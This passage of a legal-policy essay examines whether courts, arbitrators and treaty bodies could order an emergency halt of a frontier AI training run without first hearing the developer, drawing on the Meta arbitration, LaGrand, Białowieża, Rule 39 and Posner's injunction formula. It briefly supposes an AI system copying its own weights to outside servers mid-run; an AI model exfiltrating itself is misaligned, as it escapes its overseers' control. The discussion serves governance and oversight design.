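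The best-known recent order against an absent party came from an American arbitration. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed a severance agreement in 2017, promising not to disparage the company and to take disputes to arbitration. Her memoir, *Careless People*, makes serious allegations about its executives. Meta applied for emergency relief on Friday 7 March 2025. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out, and issued the order on 12 March.

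Wynn-Williams did not attend. In her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she says that Meta had sent its notice only to an email address she had not used in years. She argues that Meta knew how to reach her, because it later sent the order to her current address and to her home in London. If her account is right, she was in much the same position as a respondent who had no notice, although the procedure required notice.

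KQED quoted Gowen's findings that Meta had shown a likelihood of success on its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief. The order required Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication. It also barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta.

The publisher, Macmillan, did attend the hearing, and argued that it had never agreed to arbitrate. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that Gowen issued no order against it. The book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. An AI halt could fail in the same way if a company that never signed the contract already had a copy of the weights and was free to release them.

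Six days after Gowen made the order, Wynn-Williams asked him to lift it, and he refused on 31 March. A different arbitrator took over in May to decide the whole dispute, but the order was still in force in June 2026, fifteen months after the hearing she had missed. By then Meta was seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the agreement, according to Fortune (2026).

The order's wording also caused trouble, because it banned "promoting" the book without defining the word. In March 2026 Meta complained of "ongoing and flagrant violations" after Wynn-Williams spoke at events in Britain, where she says she avoided mentioning the company. The new arbitrator told her she could speak about certain subjects in her field. An order to stop "training" could easily cause similar arguments about which jobs on a cluster it covers.

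Wynn-Williams has since asked a federal judge in California to set the order aside. Meta replies that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The judge is not known to have ruled.

A clear notice clause in an AI contract could prevent the argument about the email address. Keeping an emergency order from lasting more than a year would be harder, unless the contract set an end date.

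### Orders without notice since June 2026

The ICC's rules did not mention preliminary orders until the ICC changed them on 1 June 2026. Before then, some ICC emergency arbitrators were willing to infer a power to protect an application while it was pending, according to A&O Shearman, but an applicant could not rely on them to do so.

The new provision, Article 7 of Appendix IV, lets a party ask for an order "directing another party not to frustrate the purpose of the Application". If the inspectorate asks for one before the developer has received the application, the ICC's staff send the request and the application to the emergency arbitrator and notify the developer only after the arbitrator has decided on the request. The developer then gets an immediate chance to respond, after which the arbitrator can modify the order (ICC, 2026).

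The staff notify the developer even if the arbitrator refuses the order. If an inspectorate asks for secrecy and loses, the developer therefore learns everything while no order protects the logs. The inspectorate should ask for secrecy only if its evidence is strong enough that it expects to win.

The new power is useful during the ICC's fifteen-day wait for a decision, but much less useful in an emergency that will be over by Monday. Appointing the arbitrator can take two days, and Article 7 sets no deadline for deciding on a preliminary order. In the invented case, the arbitrator might not take office until 04:00 on Monday, when the court could already be about to hear both sides.

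The article is also short. CYK's *Arbitration Update* (2026) points out that the article sets no test for granting an order and, unlike the English courts, does not require the applicant to be candid or to promise to cover the respondent's loss. Mondaq suggests that the ICC will probably appoint very experienced arbitrators in such cases, because the rules leave so much to their judgement.

The parties' promise to comply also does not mention preliminary orders. It refers to the emergency arbitrator's "Order", which the rules define as the decision at the end of the emergency procedure, separately from a "Preliminary Order". An arbitrator would probably expect the developer to obey a preliminary order anyway, but a developer looking for an excuse could argue that it never promised to. The contract could settle this with one sentence promising to comply with preliminary orders.

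### Singapore and the UN's model law

The Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) introduced a similar order, the *protective preliminary order*, in January 2025, with much tighter deadlines. The centre tries to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours of receiving the application and payment, and the arbitrator then has 24 hours to decide on the order (SIAC, 2025). If the inspectorate applied and paid at 04:00 on Saturday, it could have an answer by 04:00 on Monday, assuming the centre's president accepted the application without delay.

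Singapore's rules, published by SIAC, are also stricter about what happens next. Within 12 hours of receiving the decision from the centre, the applicant must send the respondent every document in the case and an account of anything it told the arbitrator orally. It must then certify that it has done so or explain how it tried to. If it does neither, the order ends after three days instead of the usual fourteen. The arbitrator must hear the respondent as early as practicable and rule promptly on any objection.

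These rules suit an AI case well because a developer's engineers would have the inspectorate's whole argument and could start checking the log extract on the day they learned of the order.

Both institutions borrowed the idea from a model law on arbitration written by the UN Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (1985), which countries can adopt in whole or in part. Articles 17B and 17C, added in 2006, cover preliminary orders. Article 17B lets a tribunal make one without notice only if it considers that telling the respondent about the request would risk frustrating the measure the applicant wants. Under Article 17C, the tribunal must notify all parties immediately after its decision and hear the respondent as soon as practicable.

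Article 17C also states that a preliminary order binds the parties but that no court may enforce it. This was a compromise between countries that disagreed about whether arbitrators should act on one side's word at all. If a developer ignored such an order, the inspectorate could not ask a judge to fine the developer for disobeying it. The inspectorate would have to apply for a court order instead, as it could have done from the start.

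Some countries do not accept even this. CYK notes that England has not enacted Article 17B. Australia's arbitration statute forbids these preliminary orders, while Hong Kong's allows them. The contract should therefore place the arbitration in a country whose law permits the orders the parties want.

An emergency arbitrator's later decision, made after hearing both sides, is easier to enforce. Singapore's courts can enforce such a decision, and since August 2025 English courts have been able to support an emergency arbitrator when a party disobeys the arbitrator's order.

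A preliminary order still has some force even without court enforcement. A&O Shearman expect that a party which disobeys may have to pay more of the costs, and that the tribunal may draw conclusions against it. A leading developer would hardly notice the costs, but would have more reason to worry that the tribunal would assume any missing logs would have proved the inspectorate right.

| | SCC | ICC | SIAC | UNCITRAL Model Law |
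|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order without notice? | No | Yes, since June 2026 | Yes, since January 2025 | Yes, where a country has adopted Article 17B |
| Time to appoint | 24 hours | Normally 2 days | 24 hours | None set; written for a tribunal that already exists |
| Time to decide on a preliminary order | – | None set | 24 hours | None set |
| Who informs the respondent | The institute, on receiving the application | The ICC, once the arbitrator has decided | The centre sends the order; the applicant sends all papers within 12 hours | The tribunal, immediately after deciding |

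### Would "pause this training run" qualify?

Under these rules, whether an order can be made without notice depends on the meaning of "frustrate". An order to keep logs clearly qualifies, because a developer that deleted them would leave the arbitrator with no evidence to decide on. An order not to publish the weights or send them abroad clearly qualifies too. The ICC gives the destruction of evidence and the removal of assets as examples.

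A pause is harder to justify. Suppose the inspectorate asks the arbitrator to stop the run until a tribunal decides whether it breaks the contract, and also asks for a preliminary order to stop it immediately. The inspectorate can argue that every further hour of training makes the later order less useful. But the preliminary order would grant the pause that the arbitrator is supposed to rule on after hearing both sides. If carrying on with a disputed activity always counted as frustrating a request to stop it, applicants could get almost any order without notice, despite the limit.

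Secrecy is also as hard to justify here as in court. Under the Model Law's test, the inspectorate would need evidence that telling the developer about the request would make things worse, for example by prompting it to rush to finish the run.

Timing could change the answer. If the training run has six weeks left, a two-week delay does not defeat the purpose of the application, because the arbitrator can still stop the run and order the developer to go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the run ends on Tuesday and the developer plans to publish the weights on Wednesday, the arbitrator can let the training finish and forbid publication.

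The inspectorate's strongest argument for a secret pause is that the system might copy itself to outside computers during the run. No later order could reverse that, and forbidding the developer to move the weights would not help if the system moved them itself. But the arbitrator might first consider disconnecting the cluster from the internet, which would protect the inspectorate's application without stopping the training.

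JD Supra's *Key Changes in the 2025 SIAC Arbitration Rules* describes the Singapore order more broadly, as one to preserve the status quo as well as to prevent frustration. The SIAC provision mentions only frustration, and "status quo" would not settle the matter anyway, because the developer could argue that it means a cluster that has been training for a month, and the inspectorate that it means the model as it stood on Saturday morning.

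Under the present wording, an arbitrator would probably protect the evidence and the weights without notice but refuse to pause the run before hearing from the developer. The parties can change this, because the arbitrator's power comes from their agreement. They could agree in the contract that continuing a run after a specified log event frustrates an application to halt it.

A *standstill clause* would be simpler. The developer would promise to pause the named run for, say, 72 hours as soon as it received an application. Stockholm's immediate notice would then be an advantage, since the email notifying the developer would also trigger the pause. The risk is that the inspectorate could stop an expensive run with a €20,000 application. A developer would want a limit on how often the inspectorate could do this, and compensation for false alarms.

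### Who has agreed to arbitrate

This procedure can be used only against a developer that has agreed to arbitration. Florida's attorney general and the four nonprofits cannot bring OpenAI before an emergency arbitrator in Stockholm, however good their evidence, because they have no contract with it that provides for arbitration there.

The ICC relaxed its own requirement slightly in June. Its emergency procedure used to cover only signatories of the arbitration agreement and their successors. It now also covers anyone else if the president of the ICC's arbitration court is satisfied that an arbitration agreement binding them "may exist". The ICC says the change reflects experience with 287 emergency applications since 2012.

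The change could matter for an AI company with many subsidiaries. If the parent signed the contract but a subsidiary operates the data centre, the president could let the application go ahead against both. The emergency arbitrator would then have to decide whether they had jurisdiction to make an order, and the later tribunal could disagree. The change does not help against a company with no connection to the agreement.

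The ICC's emergency procedure also cannot be used when the arbitration agreement comes from a treaty. HSF Kramer notes that since June the exclusion has covered investment protection laws as well. An international AI treaty therefore could not simply let inspectors take developers to an ICC emergency arbitrator. It could require each developer to sign a separate contract with an arbitration clause, but a developer could still object that the agreement arose from the treaty.

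The arbitration institute in Stockholm accepts emergency applications under investment treaties, and received two between 2023 and 2025. One arbitrator found no jurisdiction, and the other granted part of the request. In the second case, the parties filed 115 pages of argument and more than 200 exhibits before the decision. A dispute about a frontier training run could easily produce as much, and an arbitrator with five days to decide would struggle to read it all.

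### How a developer could come to agree

An arbitration clause may fit most naturally in a contract for computing power, because many developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies. A cloud company could require its customers to agree that an emergency arbitrator may halt a run when the company's records show a specified event. The company would see electricity and network use directly, so it would not need leaked logs.

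A cloud company may have little need for an arbitrator, though, if its contract already lets it suspend a customer that breaks the rules. It could cut off the run first, leaving the developer to ask the arbitrator for an order restoring access. The cloud company also has a strong commercial reason to leave a large customer alone. The contract would work better if the inspectorate were a party with its own right to apply for an order, and if the cloud company promised to carry out any order made. The arbitrator would then have power over the company that can physically stop the chips, whereas Gowen had no power over Macmillan.

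This would not cover developers that own their data centres. A chip manufacturer could put a similar clause in its sales contracts, but it would have less control after delivering the chips.

A government could also make arbitration a condition of a licence to train models above a certain size. The developer's consent would then be easy to prove, but a developer that could not lawfully train without a licence could say it had no real choice. A government able to pass such a law could also let a regulator or court order halts directly, which would be easier to enforce. Arbitration makes more sense for a licence that crosses borders, such as permission to use another company's model weights. The owner of the weights could seek an emergency order if the licensee began training on them in a forbidden way.

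### The model from sport

In sport, thousands of people already accept fast, binding decisions through membership rules. Athletes who enter the Olympic Games agree to take disputes to the Lausanne-based Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Since the 1996 Atlanta Games, the CAS has set up temporary panels at the Olympics that normally decide within 24 hours of an application. In cases of extreme urgency, its Olympic rules allow temporary relief before the respondent is heard.

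The anti-doping rules are a closer parallel to an AI halt. After a positive test for certain substances, the responsible sports body must suspend the athlete provisionally, without waiting for a full case. The athlete has a right to a hearing before the suspension or promptly afterwards. If the athlete's second sample does not confirm the first, the suspension based on that test ends.

The case of Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, shows how quickly this can work and how it can go wrong. On 8 February 2022, during the Beijing Winter Olympics, a laboratory reported that a sample she had given in December contained a banned heart drug. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her the same day. Its disciplinary committee heard her the next day and lifted the suspension.

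The International Olympic Committee and two other bodies asked CAS to reinstate it. A panel heard the case on 13 February and refused the next day, in time for her to compete on the 15th. It thought keeping her out of the Games would do her irreparable harm. Almost two years later, another CAS panel found that she had broken the rules and banned her for four years.

Sports officials could repair some of the damage by changing the results and awarding the medals to others, but an AI panel that wrongly let a developer publish dangerous model weights would have no comparable remedy. The AI panel should therefore give more importance than the Beijing panel did to the harm of lifting a suspension too early, at least where the evidence of danger is as specific as a laboratory result.

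An association of AI developers could adopt similar rules. If a member's logs recorded a specified event, the member would have to pause the run immediately, and a standing panel would hear the member within 24 hours. In the invented case, the developer could appear before the panel by Saturday afternoon. If a false alarm took the full 24 hours to clear, the developer would lose 2.4 million accelerator-hours, half as many as in a two-day halt.

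This would be better than an ordinary emergency arbitration because nobody would have to find an arbitrator or prove irreparable harm before the pause begins. The members would have settled both matters when they wrote the rules. The panel would only have to decide whether the event had happened and whether there was a good reason to let the run continue.

The comparison with doping has limits. Accredited laboratories test for listed substances by standard methods and can check a second sample. No test for automated self-improvement is as reliable, so an association would have to start with events that a log shows clearly, such as a system contacting an outside server.

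Sports bodies can also enforce a suspension by keeping the athlete out of the stadium. An AI association could not switch off a member's data centre unless the member had given it the means or cloud companies had joined too. A developer could also leave a voluntary association and go on training and selling models, whereas an athlete who leaves the Olympic system can no longer compete in the Olympics. To keep developers from leaving, membership would have to provide something they need, such as access to chips, insurance or government contracts.

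However, consent looks less voluntary the more a developer needs membership. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 on a case brought by the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, who could not compete professionally without accepting arbitration. The court treated the arbitration as compulsory, held that CAS had to provide the guarantees of a fair trial, and found that it had failed to do so by refusing her a public hearing. An AI panel that developers could not realistically avoid would probably have to meet the same standard, including independence from the rival companies that helped to set it up.

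Those rivals would also create a competition problem, because a rule that lets companies stop a competitor's work could look like a cartel. Even a few days' delay to one company's work might help its competitors. The association would need an independent body to bring the cases, and probably advance clearance from competition authorities.

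## Orders by international courts against a state that has not been heard

If a developer broke a treaty limit, another government would bring a complaint against the developer's home state for letting it happen. The complaint could not go to an ICC emergency arbitrator, because the ICC's rules exclude disputes under treaties.

An order against a state adds a step to every halt, because the run continues until an official with power under national law stops it. The developer would not take part in the case, since only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. The developer would depend on its government to explain what the logs mean. An international inspectorate could not apply to the ICJ either, and would need a friendly government to apply on its behalf.

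International courts normally hear both states before ordering provisional measures, but three of them have acted sooner in emergencies.

### LaGrand: an order in under 24 hours

In 1984 Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder. Officials had never told them that they could ask the German consulate for help, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires this. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and set Walter's execution for 3 March.

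Germany applied to the ICJ at 19:30 Hague time on 2 March, about 27 hours before the execution. According to the ICJ's *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America), Provisional Measures* (1999), the acting president, Christopher Weeramantry, wrote to the US government the same day, asking it to act in a way that would let any order take effect. He met representatives of both countries at 09:00 the next morning. Germany asked the court to act without a hearing, and the American representative objected strongly to any order made before the court had properly heard both sides.

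The court made the order that evening at 19:15, less than four hours before the execution. All 14 judges voted for it. By then the United States had known about the application for most of a day and had objected to the procedure, but it had no chance to argue against the request itself.

Article 74 of the ICJ's rules requires the court to set a hearing when a state asks for provisional measures. Article 75 also lets the court consider such measures on its own initiative. The judges relied on Article 75, which they had never used before, and reasoned that it allowed them to skip the hearing in cases of extreme urgency.

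The court's president, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, had given up the presidency for this case but still sat as a judge. In *Separate Opinion of President Schwebel* (1999), he objected that Article 75 was meant for cases in which no state had asked for measures, but Germany had asked for them. The judges had only Germany's application before them. Schwebel called acting without a hearing "an extraordinary power, to be exercised with the utmost caution", and blamed Germany for waiting until the eve of the execution. He did not oppose the substance of the order or vote against it.

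His reading of the rules is persuasive, but following it would have meant holding the hearing after the man was dead. His complaint about Germany is stronger. A year earlier, Paraguay had brought a nearly identical case over another execution, and the court heard both sides and ruled within six days. If Germany had applied a week sooner, the court could have heard both sides before the execution.

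Germany's excuse was that it had only just learned that Arizona officials had known since 1982 that the brothers were German. Thomas Buergenthal, the American who later took Schwebel's seat, wrote in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2001) that court reports from 1984 identified the brothers as German. Their lawyers filed those reports in a federal court in March 1993, when Germany was helping them with the case. The United States could have pointed this out at a hearing. Buergenthal still found it hard to fault the judges for making the order, given what they knew that day.

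Mosk described the same weakness in the farm workers' case. A government that accuses its rival of allowing a forbidden training run may also give a self-serving account of when it found out.

### What happened to the order

The State Department sent the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The US government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that ICJ provisional measures were not binding. The Court refused to intervene, citing Germany's late filing and limits on its own jurisdiction. The governor rejected the Arizona clemency board's recommendation of a 60-day reprieve, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

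Germany continued the case, and the United States filed its full written defence about a year later. In June 2001 the ICJ (2001) ruled for the first time that its provisional measures are binding. Its founding statute was ambiguous, since the English text uses "ought to be taken" while the French is closer to "must". The judges therefore relied on the purpose of the power and reasoned that a court that settles disputes by binding judgments must be able to stop one side from destroying what the dispute is about. They also held that an order can be binding even though the court cannot enforce it.

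The court found by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached the order. It acknowledged that officials had very little time, but thought they could at least have asked the governor for a temporary stay. The order required the United States to "take all measures at its disposal", but not to achieve any particular result. Under an AI order with the same wording, a government might comply just by sending the developer a letter asking it to stop. A better order would require the government to have the named run stopped by a stated hour.

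Enforcement is still weak. As *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* points out, the ICJ can report disobedience to the UN Security Council but rarely does. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto a Security Council resolution. American courts may not enforce an order either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that they could not directly enforce an ICJ judgment about consular rights without legislation.

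The ICJ's rules also have no equivalent of the return hearing. Under Article 76, the court can cancel or change provisional measures if "some change in the situation" justifies it, and it must let both sides comment first. A state that was never heard may want to argue that the order was wrong from the start, but that is not obviously a change in the situation. If a developer's engineers showed on Sunday that the inspectorate had misread the log, their government would have to present that as such a change.

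The court also usually acts more slowly than it did in *LaGrand*. Ukraine asked for measures against Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022, and the court issued its order 18 days later. Russia did not attend the hearing. In March 2024 the court tightened an earlier order against Israel without a hearing, but only after receiving Israel's written comments. Written comments would suit an AI case well, since a government could send an engineer's explanation of a log within hours.

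### The Białowieża Forest: one judge, one week

The Białowieża Forest, on Poland's border with Belarus, includes one of the largest surviving parts of Europe's ancient woodland. In 2016 Poland sharply increased the logging it allowed there, citing an outbreak of bark beetles. The European Commission, which checks that EU countries follow EU law, considered this a breach of EU rules protecting habitats and birds.

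The European Commission sued Poland at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) over logging on 20 July 2017. It asked the court to issue an interim order without waiting for Poland's observations, according to the CJEU's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017). Article 160(7) of the court's rules allows this, and also lets the judge change or cancel the order later even if neither side asks. The court's vice-president, acting alone, granted the order on 27 July. Poland had to stop the logging except where there was a threat to public safety.

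The court issued the order before Poland answered, but Poland already knew about the complaint. *Commission calls for immediate suspension of logging in Poland's Białowieża Forest* explains that the Commission had sent Poland a formal opinion in April and given it a month to comply. EU law normally requires these steps before the Commission can sue a member state. In an AI emergency there might be no time for them, and a judge who then ruled without a hearing would know nothing of the state's position.

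Poland first argued its case orally on 11 September, 46 days after the order. The Commission said that logging had continued, and Poland replied that it was removing dangerous trees, which the order permitted. On 20 November the Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges, confirmed the order and narrowed the safety exception. It also warned that Poland would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it disobeyed. Poland objected that the court had no power to threaten a penalty at this stage, but the judges held that they could do what was needed to make an interim order effective. In April 2018 the court ruled that Poland had broken EU law.

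The CJEU does not publish dissenting opinions, so nobody outside the court knows whether any judge had doubts about acting before Poland replied. The long wait for a hearing is also a serious objection. In the invented case, stopping the frontier training run for 46 days would idle 100,000 accelerators, losing about 110 million accelerator-hours before a judge heard the developer.

The harm in Białowieża was also easier to see. Nobody can replace a centuries-old tree, so each day of logging did permanent damage, which may not be true of each day of training an AI model.

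The EU is much better than the ICJ at making a state obey. In 2021 the CJEU ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for ignoring its order to stop mining coal at Turów. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

### Rule 39: a duty judge and a few hours

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Under Rule 39 of its rules, it can tell a state not to do something that would cause irreparable harm to a person's human rights. Many requests come from people about to be deported or extradited. A single judge can decide these requests, sometimes within hours and on the applicant's papers alone.

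On 14 June 2022 a duty judge at the European Court of Human Rights told the United Kingdom not to send an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda on a flight due to leave that evening, and the flight never took off. British ministers objected that an unnamed judge had made the decision without hearing the government. The court has since begun to name the judges who make these decisions. A government can ask the court to lift such an order, and the court sometimes issues one for only a few days while it questions the government.

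Rule 39 measures became binding in much the same way as the ICJ's. In March 1999 Turkey extradited two men to Uzbekistan nine days after the European Court of Human Rights had asked it to wait. In *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), the court cited *LaGrand* and held by fourteen votes to three that Turkey had breached its duty not to obstruct complaints to the court. The three dissenting judges argued that the European Convention on Human Rights gives the court no power to make binding interim orders and that judges should not create one. Governments drafting an AI treaty can avoid this argument by stating the power in the text.

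The Strasbourg court is the fastest of the three, but its speed depends on the questions being easy. A judge can tell from a flight booking when someone will be deported, and delaying the flight usually does the state little harm. The court's staff normally process requests only on working days, so an application sent at 04:00 on a Saturday might wait until Monday.

| | LaGrand | Białowieża | Rule 39 |
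|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act before hearing the state | Article 75 of the ICJ's rules | Article 160(7) of the CJEU's rules | Rule 39 of the Strasbourg court's rules |
| Who decides | The full court, 14 judges | The vice-president alone, then 15 judges | Often one judge |
| Time from request to order | Just under 24 hours | 7 days | Sometimes a few hours |
| When the state is heard | Briefly on procedure before the order; fully in the main case | 46 days after the order | When it answers the court's questions or asks it to lift the measure |
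| Means of pressure | Report to the Security Council | Daily penalties | A later finding that the state broke the Convention |

### Which court could hear a complaint now

No international court could currently hear a complaint that a state had let a developer break an agreed limit on AI training, because no treaty sets such a limit. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international AI treaty, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members are to settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

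A government could instead claim that another state had breached its general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, which the ICJ recognized in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). But the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, either in a treaty or by a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The claim could go ahead between, for example, Germany and Japan, which have both accepted the court's jurisdiction with conditions, but not against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

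The CJEU could order an EU country to enforce EU law against a developer. But the EU's AI Act does not cap training, and it already lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, so the Commission would seldom need to sue a government to do either.

A resident of Britain or France could argue before the European Court of Human Rights that the government was failing in its duty to protect lives from a dangerous AI system. The court has recognised a similar duty for dangerous industries. But an applicant would have to show an imminent danger to identifiable people, and a 10% chance that a run has crossed a technical limit is unlikely to be enough.

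### Emergency powers in the draft agreements

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would sign the treaty first, and other countries would join later (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

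Under Article IV of the draft, a new international technical body, rather than a court, could order an emergency pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until that body considered the run safe to continue. The article does not require a hearing before or after the order. A government that discovered a run above the legal limit would also have to report and halt it, and would need the technical body's permission to let it resume.

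The proposed treaty does set an expiry date for another emergency power. The head of the technical body could lower the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. A pause order is at least as drastic for the developer it stops, so it should have a similar time limit.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Council, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. Either could therefore cancel a pause imposed on one of its own developers' runs. A pause would be most secure against countries without a veto, which have fewer frontier developers. The veto may be needed to get the US and China to sign, but it seriously weakens the emergency power.

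The draft's limits are at least easy to check. The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of AI training. If the accelerators in the invented case were Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, they would pass that limit in just under three hours. An inspector could prove the breach by counting chips and hours.

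The timetable for disputes is fast by diplomatic standards. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, during which the hypothetical run would use 12 million accelerator-hours. Inspectors must get access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. The Council must approve inspections unanimously, so the US and China could each block one on its own territory.

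Article XII is the draft's clearest case of action before a hearing. A government with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project or attack its data centre. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain itself publicly, but the Council would review the attack only afterwards, so the accused state could get its first hearing after it had been attacked. The drafters hope that disputes will move quickly enough for governments to wait for a ruling, which is a good argument for adding a judge who can order a short halt within hours.

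A related draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Article IV* gives a similar power to pause training, but to a different council. Its fifteen member countries would decide by majority, and would vote on an urgent change to the limits if they could not agree within 24 hours. No country would have a veto, so the council could approve an inspection even if the state concerned objected. This makes the emergency power more credible, but probably makes the treaty harder for the United States or China to accept.

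The idea of a treaty with emergency powers is older than either draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included plans for detecting and halting dangerous AI development.

### What a treaty would need

A treaty that allowed a short halt before the state had been heard should settle at least the following points:

- Which court has jurisdiction. Every member should accept it when joining, and withdrawal should not affect pending cases or take effect immediately. The United States left the agreement that had given the ICJ jurisdiction in *LaGrand* in 2005.
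- Who can apply. The inspectorate should be able to go to the judge directly, as the European Commission does, because a government may stay silent to protect its relations with the accused state.
- A judge on duty at all hours. One judge from an uninvolved country should be able to make a first order alone, with technical advisers on call. Assembling fourteen judges took the ICJ most of a day.
- A trigger that someone can check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A computing limit or a specified log event would meet that test much better than "worrisome" behaviour.
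- Notice to the state. Each government should keep a contact point open day and night, and the developer should have the right to speak to the judge too.
- A named national official with the legal power to stop the run. Otherwise the order may travel from one office to another, as it did in Arizona.
- Automatic expiry. The first order should end after 72 hours unless a larger panel has heard the state and the developer and renewed it. The state should not have to prove that anything has changed.
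- A penalty that the treaty body can collect, for example from a deposit that each member pays on joining.

Secrecy is less useful against a state than against a company. The state has to carry out the order, so it will learn of the accusation within hours anyway, and a government determined to protect its developer can refuse to comply. An application without notice makes sense mainly when inspectors are already in the data centre and can secure the logs themselves.

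Under these rules, the inspectorate in the invented case could call the state's contact point at 02:15 on Saturday and show the duty judge the log extract at 03:00, with an official and one of the developer's engineers on the line. If the judge ordered a halt at 05:00, the order would expire at 05:00 on Tuesday. The state would get a brief hearing before the order and a full one within three days, which is more than the ICJ gave the United States in 1999.

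## Weighing the harms on one side's evidence

A judge who takes the inspectorate's call at 05:00 on Saturday can mistakenly halt a lawful training run or let a dangerous one continue. An emergency arbitrator or a treaty court's duty judge would face the same choice with the same few pages of evidence.

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that judges deciding on urgent orders should try to minimise the harm that such mistakes are likely to cause. Eight years later a federal appeals judge in Chicago turned the idea into a formula. According to Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if

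P × H(denial) > (1 − P) × H(grant)

*P* is the probability that the applicant will win at trial. *H(denial)* is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses an order that the applicant deserved. *H(grant)* is the irreparable harm to the respondent if the judge makes an order that the applicant did not deserve. Each side of the inequality is the harm from a mistake multiplied by the chance of making it. If the applicant has a 40% chance of winning, *H(denial)* must be more than one and a half times *H(grant)* to justify the order.

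### The formula and the four-part test

Posner wrote that "the formula is new; the analysis it capsulizes is standard". The formula includes the applicant's chance of winning, the irreparable harm and the balance of hardship. Harm to outsiders, which courts usually discuss under the public interest, goes on the side of the inequality where it belongs.

The two tests can lead to opposite results. Under the formula, a very large harm can make up for a small chance of winning. Posner's court, the Seventh Circuit, had already adopted this approach in words rather than algebra in *Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries* (1984), holding that the less likely an applicant is to win, the more heavily the balance of harms must favour it. *Winter* does not allow this trade-off, because the applicant must pass each part of the test separately. The Seventh Circuit has since moved closer to *Winter* and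 now requires a strong showing that the applicant will win.

An inspectorate in a US court could therefore use the formula to argue about the balance of hardship, but not to make up for a weak case. The formula is closer to Hoffmann's approach in *Olint*. Drafters of a new AI law or treaty could adopt it if they wanted judges to act on small chances of very large harm.

Judge Luther Swygert dissented in *American Hospital Supply*, partly because Posner never assigned a number to any symbol in his formula. The facts support Swygert. The dispute was about a contract to distribute surgical staplers, and estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million. Posner could say only that the threatened loss was "substantial". The harm from a training run is much harder to estimate than the value of unsold staplers.

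Swygert also expected lawyers to "dress their arguments in quantitative clothing". That is a real danger, but rough numbers can still be useful if the judge writes them down. Cogdill (2024), in *The Law of Vibes*, argues that the standard for preliminary injunctions should limit the effect of judges' biases. A biased judge can still choose biased numbers, but a developer that reads "I assume a 10% chance of a breach" knows what to challenge at the return hearing. It learns much less from a bare finding that the hardships favour the inspectorate.

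### The invented case in numbers

All of the following inputs are assumptions:

- An idle accelerator costs the developer $2 an hour, so 100,000 of them cost $4.8 million a day.
- The inspectorate has a 10% chance of being right, both about what the log shows and about the law.
- If the inspectorate is wrong, the developer loses the idle time, cannot recover it and loses nothing else.
- If the inspectorate is right, the run will cause serious harm unless someone stops it, and an order would prevent all of that harm.

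A US order without notice can last 14 days, which would cost the developer $67.2 million. At P = 0.1, the inspectorate is nine times as likely to be wrong as right, so the harm prevented has to be more than nine times the cost of the halt. A 14-day halt is justified if the harm exceeds about $605 million. A two-day halt costs $9.6 million and is justified if the harm exceeds $86.4 million.

These thresholds are averages over all the possible outcomes of a real breach. A breach that had a 1% chance of causing $60.5 billion of damage and was otherwise harmless would just about reach the 14-day threshold.

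The calculation also assumes that the limit legally binds the developer, since the inspectorate's original 10% estimate covered only whether the run had crossed it. If the inspectorate's lawyers think there is an even chance that the limit is binding, P falls to 5% and the 14-day threshold rises to about $1.28 billion.

### Whether to skip the hearing

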